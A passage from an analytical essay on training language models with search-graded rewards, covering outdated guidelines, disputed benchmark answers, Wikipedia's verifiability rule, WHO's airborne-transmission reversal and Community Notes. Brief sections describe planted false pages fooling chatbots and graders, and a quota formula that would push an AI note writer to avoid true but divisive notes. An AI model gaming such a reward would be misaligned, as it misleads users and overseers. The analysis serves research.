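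The mixed results of 2010 would cause a problem for Binary RAR. If six of the eight passages it retrieves recommend the stockings and two advise against them, its instructions, read literally, give 0 to both "yes" and "no", because each contradicts at least one passage. An answer that doesn't address the question gets 1. Chen's grader looks for support instead, so it might find some for either answer. A grader could compare the passages' dates and rely on the newer ones, but neither design requires this.

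Saving the documents in advance, as Binary RAR does, can also prolong the period when the wrong answer is rewarded. If a developer saved the pages in 2008 and trained a model on them in 2011, "yes" would still earn the full reward.

### Do models keep up with changed answers?

In both of these search-graded designs, a model answers from memory, so it matters which version of a changed answer it remembers. Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the questions without giving them any documents. On the 512 questions whose answers had changed, the models gave the outdated verdict 32.0% to 40.6% of the time. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, came out between 2023 and January 2025, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

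Vladika and colleagues interpret this as reliance on outdated knowledge, but a better reading is that these models mostly didn't know the answer in any version, and most leaned slightly towards the old one. There were only three possible verdicts, so a model that chose at random would have picked the outdated one a third of the time. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 picked it slightly less often than that, and the other six picked it two to seven percentage points more often. The results by year are more convincing. On the full set of questions, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any year before, as one would expect if models had memorised older findings better.

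Newer models do much better when given the new evidence. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, built a test called ChronoEvo from 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines. They gave each model the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and asked what doctors should now do. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and applied the whole revision. The table gives the percentages for five of the 14 models.

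| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Applied it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

Every model recognised more changes than it fully applied. The gap was 20 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, and larger models in the same family did not reliably have smaller gaps.

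Models rarely kept the old advice. Of the answers from Qwen3-4B, the model Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, 5.9% kept outdated content, although 41.5% failed to apply the revision fully. More often, the model left out a qualification or got the strength of the recommendation or the group of patients wrong. Two doctors examined 300 of its answers, a sample chosen to include many problem cases, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically incorrect.

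The gap between recognising a revision and applying it was widest when one recommendation replaced another. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of these replacements but fully applied only 41.1%. Telling the model to prioritise the revised evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share of revisions it fully applied barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%.

A search-based grader has a related task whenever it retrieves both an old guideline and its replacement. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that supplying the new guideline is not enough, although they didn't test how well models grade answers against conflicting documents. A grader could detect that the advice on a drug had changed and still approve an answer that recommends the drug for the wrong patients.

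### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

In the studies discussed so far, later evidence provided a standard for judging earlier sources. The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam is harder to settle because the two sides used different standards. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark of difficult academic questions, organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the official answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions against published papers. It found that the literature directly conflicted with about 29% of the answers and supported about half, while around 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*).

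The selection process made wrong answers more likely, because the organisers accepted questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that test. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the exam paper published in *Nature*, reports more than 70,000 attempts and about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Suppose that 5% of 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer, and that models gave the same wrong answer to 5% of those. The other 3,325 would get through and make up about 26% of the 13,000. Expert reviewers then reduced the set to 2,500 public questions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

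Humanity's Last Exam reports an expert disagreement rate of about 18% from its own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimates 15.4% for the whole public set. The paper attributes much of the difference from FutureHouse's figure to method. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the official answer. The exam also includes questions based on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search often can't confirm.

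Such conflicts can turn out very differently, as two of FutureHouse's examples show. One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The exam's answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the American standard as applying that limit to vials, while ampoules are for immediate use. They suspect the mistake came from a misleading slide in a California pharmacy presentation, and they note that AI research tools often reach the exam's answer in the same way. A grader that found the slide would probably have approved the exam's answer.

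The other question is about snakeflies, a group of predatory insects. The exam's answer is that people have recorded adults feeding on nectar. FutureHouse found such records for related insects but no good source for snakeflies. That is much weaker evidence of a mistake, because the lack of a source doesn't contradict the answer, and one overlooked field record would make it true.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later audited all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*, a project by the Chinese company Alibaba. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. They also corrected the wording of questions and the explanations behind the answers, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

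Models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had been revised. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. This suggests that many answers marked wrong on the original exam were correct, but some of the rise could come from clearer questions. Some could also come from the team's use of leading models' answers to help find suspect questions and suggest repairs, which could have moved the answer key towards what models tend to say. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

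One correction, to a question about speculative decoding, is debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having one model draft text and another accept or reject each piece. The question is what share of the draft is accepted if both are the same model. The exam's answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors can produce slightly different numbers in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1. Their answer is right for the algorithm, but the original could be right for a real computer. A grader would need to know which of the two the question was about, and neither answer key shows that.

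### Retracted papers, circular citations and planted claims

Search results can also support claims that specialists have already rejected. When a journal retracts a paper, the text usually stays online, and copies on other sites may lack the retraction notice. Binary RAR's grader reads short passages, so it could be given a retracted paper's results without the notice at the top of the page. This does little harm in a famous case such as the 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010, because a search on the subject now returns plenty of rebuttals. The danger is greater when an obscure paper is the only document on its question.

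Circular citation makes one source look like several. In 2008 an American student invented the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to Wikipedia. Newspapers and books repeated it, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of these reports as evidence. Consulting more documents doesn't help if they all repeat the same one, because copies are no more likely to be right than the original. Language models can add to the problem if people publish a model's mistakes online, because a live search may later retrieve them as support.

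Some people publish false pages on purpose. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of the tests. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network was spreading, so the rate for ordinary questions should be much lower.

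A planted claim is most likely to get past a grader when nobody else has written about the subject, because no other page contradicts it. Under Chen's reward, it would score higher than a true novel claim on the same subject.

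## What happened when people made published sources the standard?

Wikipedia's volunteer editors accept or reject a claim based on whether a reliable source has published it, much as a search-based grader does. Under the April 2024 wording of Wikipedia's verifiability policy, even editors who are certain a fact is true cannot add it to an article until a reliable source has published it.

The policy's wording was once blunter: "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth". "Verifiability" meant readers could check that a reliable source had already published the material. The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth*, which defends the rule against a critic, quotes the old opening paragraph in full.

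The phrase was easy to misread as indifference to truth. *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by Wikipedia editors, says it set only a minimum requirement, so a claim needed a published source but could still be left out if it had one. In October 2011, after almost a year of argument, editors voted on a compromise wording. One supporter wrote in Wikipedia's *verifiability rfc* (2011) that the new wording kept all the intended meanings and reduced the unintended ones. By 2024 the phrase appeared only in a footnote, but the requirement had hardly changed.

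The ban on original research stops editors from combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. It also steers them towards secondary sources, such as history books, and away from primary ones, such as court records. Under the rule on due weight, editors should cover each view roughly in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, and can omit views held by only a tiny minority. When sources disagree, editors attribute each view to the people who hold it, so an article can report a minority view without endorsing it.

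### The Haymarket trial

In 1886 somebody threw a bomb during an anarchist rally in Chicago. Police officers died, and a court tried a group of anarchists for the bombing. For years Wikipedia's article on the case stated that the prosecution "did not offer evidence connecting any of the defendants with the bombing".

Timothy Messer-Kruse, a historian at Bowling Green State University, had studied the case for about a decade and knew that the prosecution had offered a great deal of evidence, some of which he lists in *The “Undue Weight” of Truth on Wikipedia* (2012). The court heard 118 witnesses, many of whom described secret meetings, coded messages or bomb-making. Chemists testified that a bomb from one anarchist's home contained a mix of metals similar to that in a piece of shrapnel from a dead officer's body. One defendant's own lawyers admitted that he had spent the afternoon before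 the rally building bombs.

A historian could accept all this and still think the evidence was weak or the trial unfair. But the sentence in the article was about whether the prosecution had offered evidence, and anyone could check that in the trial record, which the Library of Congress had put online.

In 2009 Messer-Kruse deleted the sentence and explained why, citing the testimony and one of his own peer-reviewed articles. By his account, an editor restored it within minutes and told him not to replace the majority's view with a minority one. He tried again, and an editor replied that court documents were primary sources and that Wikipedia required published books. Another editor explained that if most reliable sources repeat a flawed account, Wikipedia will repeat it too. An editor reversed his third attempt as "possible vandalism", and Messer-Kruse gave up.

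Two years later, after publishing a book on the trial, he tried again, and his correction lasted five minutes. The reply he received was that if all historians but one say the sky was green in 1888, Wikipedia must write that most say it was green and one says it was blue. *Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder* (Skomorokh, 2012), an article in Wikipedia's own newspaper, quotes the reply.

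Messer-Kruse described all this in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* on 12 February 2012. By 27 February, Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012) was reporting that editors had removed the sentence and that volunteers were making his other changes. Seton Hall University's *Does Wikipedia Tell the Truth?* notes that the book had done little to improve the article and that serious discussion began only after the essay. The trial record had been available all along, but many more people were now paying attention.

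A search-graded reward would probably have had the same problem. In 2009 it would have rewarded the answer "no evidence", and the 2011 book would have been one search result among many. Messer-Kruse mentions a bibliography of 1,530 titles on the case and says scholars had published the same ideas for over a century. A grader that counts sources would treat those titles as nearly 1,530 confirmations, although many of the writers may never have consulted the transcript.

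### Was the rule to blame?

Several editors thought, with some reason, that Messer-Kruse had been unlucky or impatient. One counted only about a dozen edits from him in 2009 and another dozen in 2011. Another found that he had tried to cite a blog, which Wikipedia seldom allows. A third had trouble matching his story to the site's edit history. Some details of his account are therefore in doubt, but nobody disputes that the sentence was there and that editors later removed it.

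Editors also caused some of the trouble by applying the rules badly. Among other changes, Messer-Kruse wanted to remove a statement that most of the dead officers had been shot by their own side. An editor who looked into it wrote that no published source supported the statement. If so, the sourcing rule called for removing it, and the person who reversed him was defending a claim that should never have been in the article. Another editor thought the article was long enough to include Messer-Kruse's view as a minority position, which the due-weight rule permits.

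The better defence is that the rule lets strangers write an encyclopedia together. Editors are mostly anonymous and can't tell a professor from someone who falsely claims to be one. *Verifiability, and truth* explains that they leave the question to third parties instead of fighting over what each of them considers true. Tkacz (2012), a paper on how Wikipedia replaced truth with neutrality and verifiability, describes the same argument, that people who disagree about the facts can still work together. Following this logic, one editor told Messer-Kruse that he should first change the consensus among scholars.

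The rule should also keep out much more error than truth. None of these sources measured this, but the earlier arithmetic about departing from good sources also applies to editors. If five of every 100 edits that contradict most sources are right, editors who accept 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones would let in four corrections and 19 errors.

Wikipedia can still include such claims. Under its policy, an exceptional claim needs several high-quality sources, and contradiction of the prevailing view is a warning sign. A claim can meet that high standard once enough specialists accept it.

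An automatic grader has less need for Wikipedia's caution about primary sources, which exists because a volunteer might misread them and no one is obliged to check. A grader can read a whole trial transcript in seconds, and for a question like "did the prosecution offer any evidence?" the transcript is a better source than any history book. The grader would be less reliable on "were the defendants guilty?", because it would have to weigh the evidence itself, and a one-sided selection could easily skew its answer.

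### Health authorities as the standard

During the COVID-19 pandemic, large platforms used a narrower standard than Wikipedia's. They checked some claims against the current positions of a few health authorities, mainly the World Health Organization (WHO).

On 28 March 2020, WHO (2020) posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" and explained that the droplets carrying the virus were too heavy to stay in the air. WHO published a more cautious technical document the next day, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), which described the main route of transmission "according to current evidence". A grader's verdict on airborne spread could therefore have depended on which of the two it found.

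*Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline from the journal *Nature*, follows what WHO said next.

| Date | WHO's position on spread through the air |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is not airborne. |
| 9 July 2020 | Short-range spread by aerosols (tiny airborne particles) in crowded, badly ventilated rooms cannot be ruled out. |
| 20 October 2020 | Aerosol spread can occur in such rooms. |
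| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols can stay suspended in the air or travel more than a metre. |
| 23 December 2021 | WHO uses the word "airborne" for this kind of spread. |

WHO took about 21 months to go from "NOT airborne" to "airborne". Part of the disagreement was about terminology. The March document separated droplets from smaller particles at about five thousandths of a millimetre, and CIDRAP's *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens* reports that WHO and other bodies later moved away from such size cutoffs. But the first statement was also factually wrong, because infectious particles can hang in the air.

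Medical Brief recounts that a group of researchers organised by the scientist Lidia Morawska emailed WHO's emergency staff to object on 1 April 2020, four days after the post, and met them by video two days later. But it also reports that Mitchell Schwaber, an outside adviser to WHO, did not think anybody had "dropped the ball", and that Dale Fisher, who chaired a WHO committee, doubted that confusion over the word had much effect on the course of the pandemic.

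Meanwhile, YouTube banned medical misinformation that contradicted what WHO or local health authorities said about COVID-19. Gigafact quotes Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, as saying that "anything that would go against World Health Organization recommendations" broke the rules. Taken literally, that rule could have banned a video by one of Morawska's colleagues.

It is less clear that YouTube ever enforced the rule this way. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy*, in a version that still covered COVID-19, limited the ban to content posing a serious risk of egregious harm. Its examples of forbidden claims about transmission were mostly far from open scientific questions, such as that 5G radio causes the disease or that it isn't contagious. YouTube also allowed exceptions for discussing a particular medical study and warned that its rules might lag behind new guidance. The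 rule could have suppressed claims of airborne transmission, but these sources don't show that it did.

The wording was also weak where WHO and a local authority disagreed, because any definite statement on the point broke the rule. Binary RAR shares this weakness. By July 2026 YouTube had retired its remaining COVID-19 rules and no longer named WHO, but it still banned transmission claims that contradict local health authorities.

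Facebook's best-known rule banned claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It began removing them on 8 February 2021, after consulting WHO and others. It stopped on 26 May, citing "ongoing investigations", according to later updates to Rosen (2020), *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*.

People often mention this case together with the airborne one, but WHO came to accept that the virus is airborne, while nobody has shown that it was manufactured. In June 2025, WHO's advisory group reported that the weight of the available evidence suggests the virus came from animals, but it left all hypotheses open because China had not shared the data needed to settle the question (WHO, 2025). In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though not with certainty.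 Even a laboratory leak would not show that the virus was man-made, since a laboratory can leak a natural virus.

Facebook's mistake was to treat an open question as settled, and it lifted the ban without conceding that the claim was true. Its list of removable claims also included "vaccines cause autism", which researchers had tested and rejected. In the airborne case, an automatic grader needs to reward a different answer. In the origin case, it needs a third verdict, "unresolved", and should deduct marks for confidently claiming either that the virus was manufactured or that it was not.

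Facebook's figures also show how widely a single judgement can be applied. In April 2020, the company put warning labels on about 50 million pieces of content based on around 7,500 fact-checking articles, or some 6,700 labels per article, using software to find the copies. This is a great advantage when an article is right, as it surely was about drinking bleach, but it spreads mistakes just as efficiently when an article is wrong. A grader that checks thousands of training answers against the same page likewise spreads that page's judgement, right or wrong.

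### Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

On the social network X, volunteers in a system called Community Notes write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. The system has no list of trusted sources. X shows a note to everybody only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

The software learns who disagrees with whom from the ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the basic model, in which a rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful:

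predicted rating = μ + (rater's intercept) + (note's intercept) + (rater's factor × note's factor)

Here μ is an overall average. The two factors represent viewpoint, and their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The note's intercept is the part of its appeal that viewpoint doesn't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

Suppose raters fall into two camps, with factors of +1 and −1, μ is 0.5, and every rater's intercept is 0. Everyone in the first camp rates note A at 1 and everyone in the second rates it at 0. Note A then has a factor of 0.5 and an intercept of 0. Each camp gives note B an average rating of 0.75, so note B has a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.25. If 80% of the raters belong to the first camp, note A would win an ordinary vote, with an average of 0.80 against 0.75, but Community Notes would rank note B higher because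 its intercept is higher.

The Community Notes that researchers have checked were almost all accurate. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* describes a study that found 657 notes on COVID-19 vaccination among 45,783 notes from the year to December 2023. A team working with an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist examined a random sample of 205 of them. According to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024), 97% were entirely accurate, 2% were partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) was inaccurate.

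This is encouraging, but medical knowledge of the topic was fairly settled and the posts often made wild claims, so the study couldn't show how the system handles a true claim that most experts reject. The notes also aren't independent of published sources. In the same sample, 93% cited sources of high or moderate credibility. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a separate study in which the odds that a rater found a note helpful were 2.33 times higher if it linked to an outside source.

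The larger problem is that the system leaves out accurate corrections. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on participation in different languages, cites a report that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues that disagreement alone can cause the rule to suppress a fact-check on a politically sensitive claim, even when the facts are clear.

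Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second axis of disagreement besides politics, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely split raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. Still, a note arguing that a health agency is wrong would probably divide raters along this axis, so a true contrarian claim could be less likely to be published than its evidence warrants.

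Agreement across camps protects against one camp's bias, but not against a mistake that both camps share, such as the 48 chromosomes of 1954.

### From a filter to a reward

All these rules began as filters on what appeared on a page or platform, and people whose claims were kept out went on believing them. Messer-Kruse could still write a book and then an essay, and Morawska's group could keep pressing WHO. Wikipedia depends on such people to produce its sources, because its own editors may not do original research.

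Rewarding a model for agreeing with sources found by search changes the model itself, making it less likely to give an answer that disagrees with them, even where nobody meant the rule to apply. An encyclopedia can reasonably ban original research, but a model that has learned to avoid it would be a poor assistant to a historian in an archive.

Filters and rewards overlap somewhat, because people learn from penalties too. Messer-Kruse stayed away for two years after an editor called his work possible vandalism. YouTube closes a channel after three strikes within 90 days, which gives its owner a good reason to avoid anything that might break the rule. But people are also motivated by curiosity and by income and reputation from elsewhere, whereas a model in this kind of training learns only from the reward.

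In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), the Community Notes team describes an AI program called the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X published. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok that the developers trained further on what people had previously found helpful. Another customised model predicts whether raters will accept a draft and discards the unpromising ones. A separate program monitors the ratings and can delete a note after as few as three.

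Human raters still decide which notes to approve, but they can't approve a note that the program has learned not to write.

The system also rations how many notes any AI writer may submit, according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − unhelpful) / (helpful + unhelpful + undecided)

A note is "undecided" when raters reach no agreement on it, and the formula ignores undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. A writer with 20 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 75 undecided has a hit rate of 15%. If it adds 25 accurate notes that split the raters, the rate falls to 12%. Like unaddressed claims under Chen's reward, these notes only enlarge the denominator, so a writer that wants a bigger quota should avoid them even when it is sure they are true.

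Human volunteers face no such quota, and by the same formula their hit rate would be about 1.4%. That low rate is partly due to carelessness and partisanship, and the Community Writer wastes much less of the raters' time. The Community Writer may well be as accurate as the volunteers whose notes the vaccine study checked. But Miller and colleagues measured how often raters found its notes helpful, not how often they were true, and the vaccine study covered notes written before X allowed AI writers.

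## Can a frontier claim be told from a fringe one before the sources catch up?

Timothy Messer-Kruse was right about the Haymarket trial, and Lidia Morawska's group was right that the coronavirus spreads through the air. But most people who contradict the published sources are wrong, so a grader that rewarded every contradiction would mostly reward mistakes. A grader would need to distinguish frontier claims, which have evidence good enough to deserve serious belief, from the far more numerous fringe claims, which contradict the consensus without such evidence.

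Suppose 10 of every 1,000 contrarian claims are true, and a filter passes 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. It passes 9 true claims and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the claims it passes are true.

The same calculation in odds is easier to adapt:

odds after passing = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a true claim passes the filter divided by the chance that a false one does, or 0.90/0.05 = 18. Before filtering, the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 99, and passing the filter raises them to 18 to 99. Departing from the sources usually becomes worthwhile at even odds, which would require a likelihood ratio of 99. A filter with that ratio that still passes 90% of the true claims can let through only 9 of the 990 false ones.

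A second filter as good as this one would raise the share of true claims to 77%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But real signs of quality overlap. For example, a paper from a famous university is more likely to appear in a famous journal.

The result depends heavily on how many contrarian claims are true to begin with.

| True claims per 1,000 | Share true after the filter | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds |
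|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 999 |
| 10 | 15% | 99 |
| 100 | 67% | 9 |
| 300 | 89% | 2.3 |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right, and the answer varies with the kind of claim. Among the theories that strangers send to physics departments, the share that are right is probably well below 1 in 1,000. In the medical trials described earlier, 13% to 40% of the tests of established practice ended in a reversal, so an established treatment that someone chose to test belongs near the bottom of the table.

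A claim with a 15% chance of being true can still be important. That chance is more than enough to justify a cheap experiment, though too low to justify telling patients that their doctors are wrong.

### Ulcers and HIV

Famous cases can show which signs were visible at the time, though they are a poor guide to base rates. Four contrarian claims from the 1980s form two pairs, each with one claim that turned out to be true and one that turned out to be false. Qualified scientists made all four claims and published them in peer-reviewed journals.

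In 1984 Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, and Robin Warren, a pathologist at the same Perth hospital, reported in *The Lancet* that they had found curved bacteria in stomach biopsies from 58 of 100 patients, including almost everyone with an ulcer. They suggested that the bacteria might help cause ulcers. Most specialists blamed stomach acid and doubted that bacteria could live in it.

Three years later Peter Duesberg, a virologist at Berkeley and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, argued in *Cancer Research* that HIV does not cause AIDS. He thought the virus infected too few cells to do much harm, and he later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and the HIV drug AZT.

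The same argument appeared in both disputes. Sceptics of the ulcer theory pointed out that many people carried the bacteria without having an ulcer, and Duesberg pointed out that many people with HIV were healthy. Both observations were correct, but they were weak evidence against causation, since an infection can cause disease in only some of its carriers or only after many years. The argument supported the consensus in one dispute and opposed it in the other, so a grader that judged arguments by their form could not have used it to tell the frontier claim from the fringe one.

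The evidence about cause was more helpful. By 1987 doctors had documented cases of AIDS in patients who had received transfusions from infected donors, which Duesberg's theory could not explain well. Later data also counted against the theory, showing that by the early 1990s British men with severe haemophilia who had caught HIV from clotting products were dying at about ten times the rate of those without HIV.

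For ulcers, by contrast, the evidence grew stronger. In 1984, a careful reader would have said that the bacteria were probably real but that their role was an open question. In 1988, Marshall's team published a trial in which ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria and in 21% of those who had got rid of them. That gave the reader good reason to believe the bacteria helped cause ulcers, well before a panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994.

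Mistaking a fringe claim for a frontier one can do great harm. As South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki took seriously doubts that HIV causes AIDS, and researchers at Harvard later estimated that his government's delays in providing treatment led to more than 330,000 deaths.

### Quasicrystals and cold fusion

In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist visiting a US government laboratory, fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese and got a pattern with tenfold symmetry. According to textbooks, no crystal could produce such a pattern, because a repeating structure can't have tenfold symmetry, much as regular pentagons can't tile a floor. Shechtman and three colleagues published the result in November 1984. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, argued for years that the pattern came from ordinary crystals that had grown together.

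In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and measured more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could explain. Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society and one of the best electrochemists in the world.

Both results seemed to break a rule, but the rules differed. Shechtman's alloy was ordered without repeating, which contradicted the assumption that every crystal repeats but not the mathematics of repeating patterns. Within weeks of the paper, the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of how a solid could have this kind of order.

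Cold fusion was harder to defend. The known fusion reactions of heavy hydrogen release roughly a trillion neutrons per second for each watt of heat, enough to kill anyone standing near the jar. Fleischmann and Pons reported a tiny fraction of that number and were unharmed. Their claim therefore required both an unknown kind of fusion and an unknown way of starting it.

Other laboratories soon tried both experiments. They saw Shechtman's pattern in his alloy and then in other alloys, and by 1987 they had grown samples large enough for X-ray tests, whose results didn't fit Pauling's explanation. Several groups announced confirmations of cold fusion in the first weeks, then withdrew them after finding faults in their detectors. Researchers at Caltech, MIT and the British laboratory at Harwell made careful attempts and found nothing. By November 1989 a panel for the US Department of Energy had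 concluded that the evidence was not convincing.

### Which signs worked at the time?

The table shows what an outsider could have known within about a year of each publication.

| | Ulcers | HIV denial | Quasicrystals | Cold fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it true? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposer already eminent | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| New observation to check | Bacteria in biopsies | None | A diffraction pattern | Unexplained heat |
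| What others found | The same bacteria | No support | The same pattern | Mostly nothing |
| Biggest problem | Many carriers had no ulcer | AIDS after infected transfusions | Ordinary crystals might imitate it | Missing neutrons |

Peer review did not separate the frontier claims from the fringe ones, and in both pairs the fringe claim came from the more eminent scientist. Four cases don't show that eminence is a bad sign in general, but a filter based on it would have accepted Duesberg and Fleischmann and rejected Marshall.

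Some signs look convincing only because we know which claims turned out to be right. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer, and he was a single patient. Robert Willner, a doctor who agreed with Duesberg, pricked himself on Spanish television with blood that he said came from a man with HIV. Their courage shows that both men believed their claims, but not that the claims were true. Rejection by the establishment is also useless as a sign, because it happened to all four claims.

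Two signs did work early: people with no stake in the claim found the effect using their own equipment, and there was an answer to the strongest contrary evidence. Neither sign was available on the day of publication. The wait was a few weeks for quasicrystals, some months for cold fusion, and, for ulcers, about a year for the bacteria and four more for the trial. In the first weeks of cold fusion, counting reported confirmations would have been misleading.

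These signs are also weaker than these four claims make them look. Two of the four were true, compared with 10 in 1,000 in the earlier example, and nobody has counted the forgotten false claims that also passed an early replication. The pairs can rule out a bad sign, but they can't show that any sign has a likelihood ratio near 99.

### Judging experts from outside

A non-specialist usually can't check a biopsy or a neutron count and has to judge the people reporting it instead. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that this is rational, even though the non-specialist lacks the evidence and may not be able to understand it. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or checked it alone. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, notes that Hardwig admits to believing many things he has no evidence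 for, because life is too short to collect it.

Hardwig called this kind of trust blind. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman replied that it need not be, because a novice can look at how the experts argue, how many others agree, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. Marshall and Duesberg show how weak the credentials can be, and Goldman was cautious about head counts too. If expert A already believes a claim, the value of B's agreement depends on another likelihood ratio:

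P(B agrees, given that A believes it and it is true) / P(B agrees, given that A believes it and it is false)

If B copies A, B is certain to agree whether A is right or wrong, so B's agreement adds no evidence. Later researchers who also counted 48 human chromosomes did look at cells, but many of them knew what number to expect, so each study added much less evidence than an independent count would have.

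Goldman considers track records the best evidence a novice has for judging experts, because a novice can often check a prediction that only an expert could make. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse arrives on the predicted day. Track records are least useful for judging a newcomer such as Marshall, who didn't have one.

These tests are difficult to apply to a language model because it can argue fluently for either side, so the quality of its argument is a poor sign of whether a claim is sound. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, add that a scientist who fabricates data risks a career, whereas an AI system has no reputation of its own to lose. They ask that its output fit established knowledge or openly flag the conflict. Marshall's and Duesberg's hypotheses could both have met that standard, since it allows open disagreement. The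 standard makes contrarian claims easier to inspect but doesn't separate the good ones from the bad.

### Should an authority's belief replace your own reasons?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds a stronger view of deference than Hardwig. She argues that if believing an authority makes you more likely to be right than working the question out yourself, the authority's belief should replace your own reasons rather than be weighed against them. People who keep weighing will sometimes overrule the authority, and if they are less reliable, the authority will usually be right when they do. The earlier example's model that was right in only 10 of its 40 departures lost accuracy this way.

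Critics such as Jennifer Lackey reply that the authority's belief is strong evidence, but that you should weigh it alongside your other evidence. Otherwise you couldn't notice when a normally excellent doctor prescribes a hundred times the usual dose.

Some arithmetic shows where the two views part. Take questions with two possible answers, an authority that is right 97% of the time, and a person whose independent judgement is right 70% of the time. When they disagree, the odds that the authority is right are

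(0.97 × 0.30) to (0.03 × 0.70), or about 14 to 1.

The person should give the authority's answer under either view. Now suppose the person has evidence of a kind that is right 99% of the time. The odds become

(0.97 × 0.01) to (0.03 × 0.99), or about 1 to 3,

and giving the authority's answer is a mistake. Weighing the evidence is better for people who can tell their 99% evidence from their 70% hunches. For those who can't, replacing their own reasons is safer. Philosophy can't settle which kind of thinker a given model is, but tests of its calibration could.

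Zagzebski holds that you should set your own reasons aside only if the authority is more reliable than you are on the question. A search-graded reward encourages more deference than that, because it favours the sources' answer on every question, including those where the model has better evidence.

### Polanyi's defence of the people who rejected him

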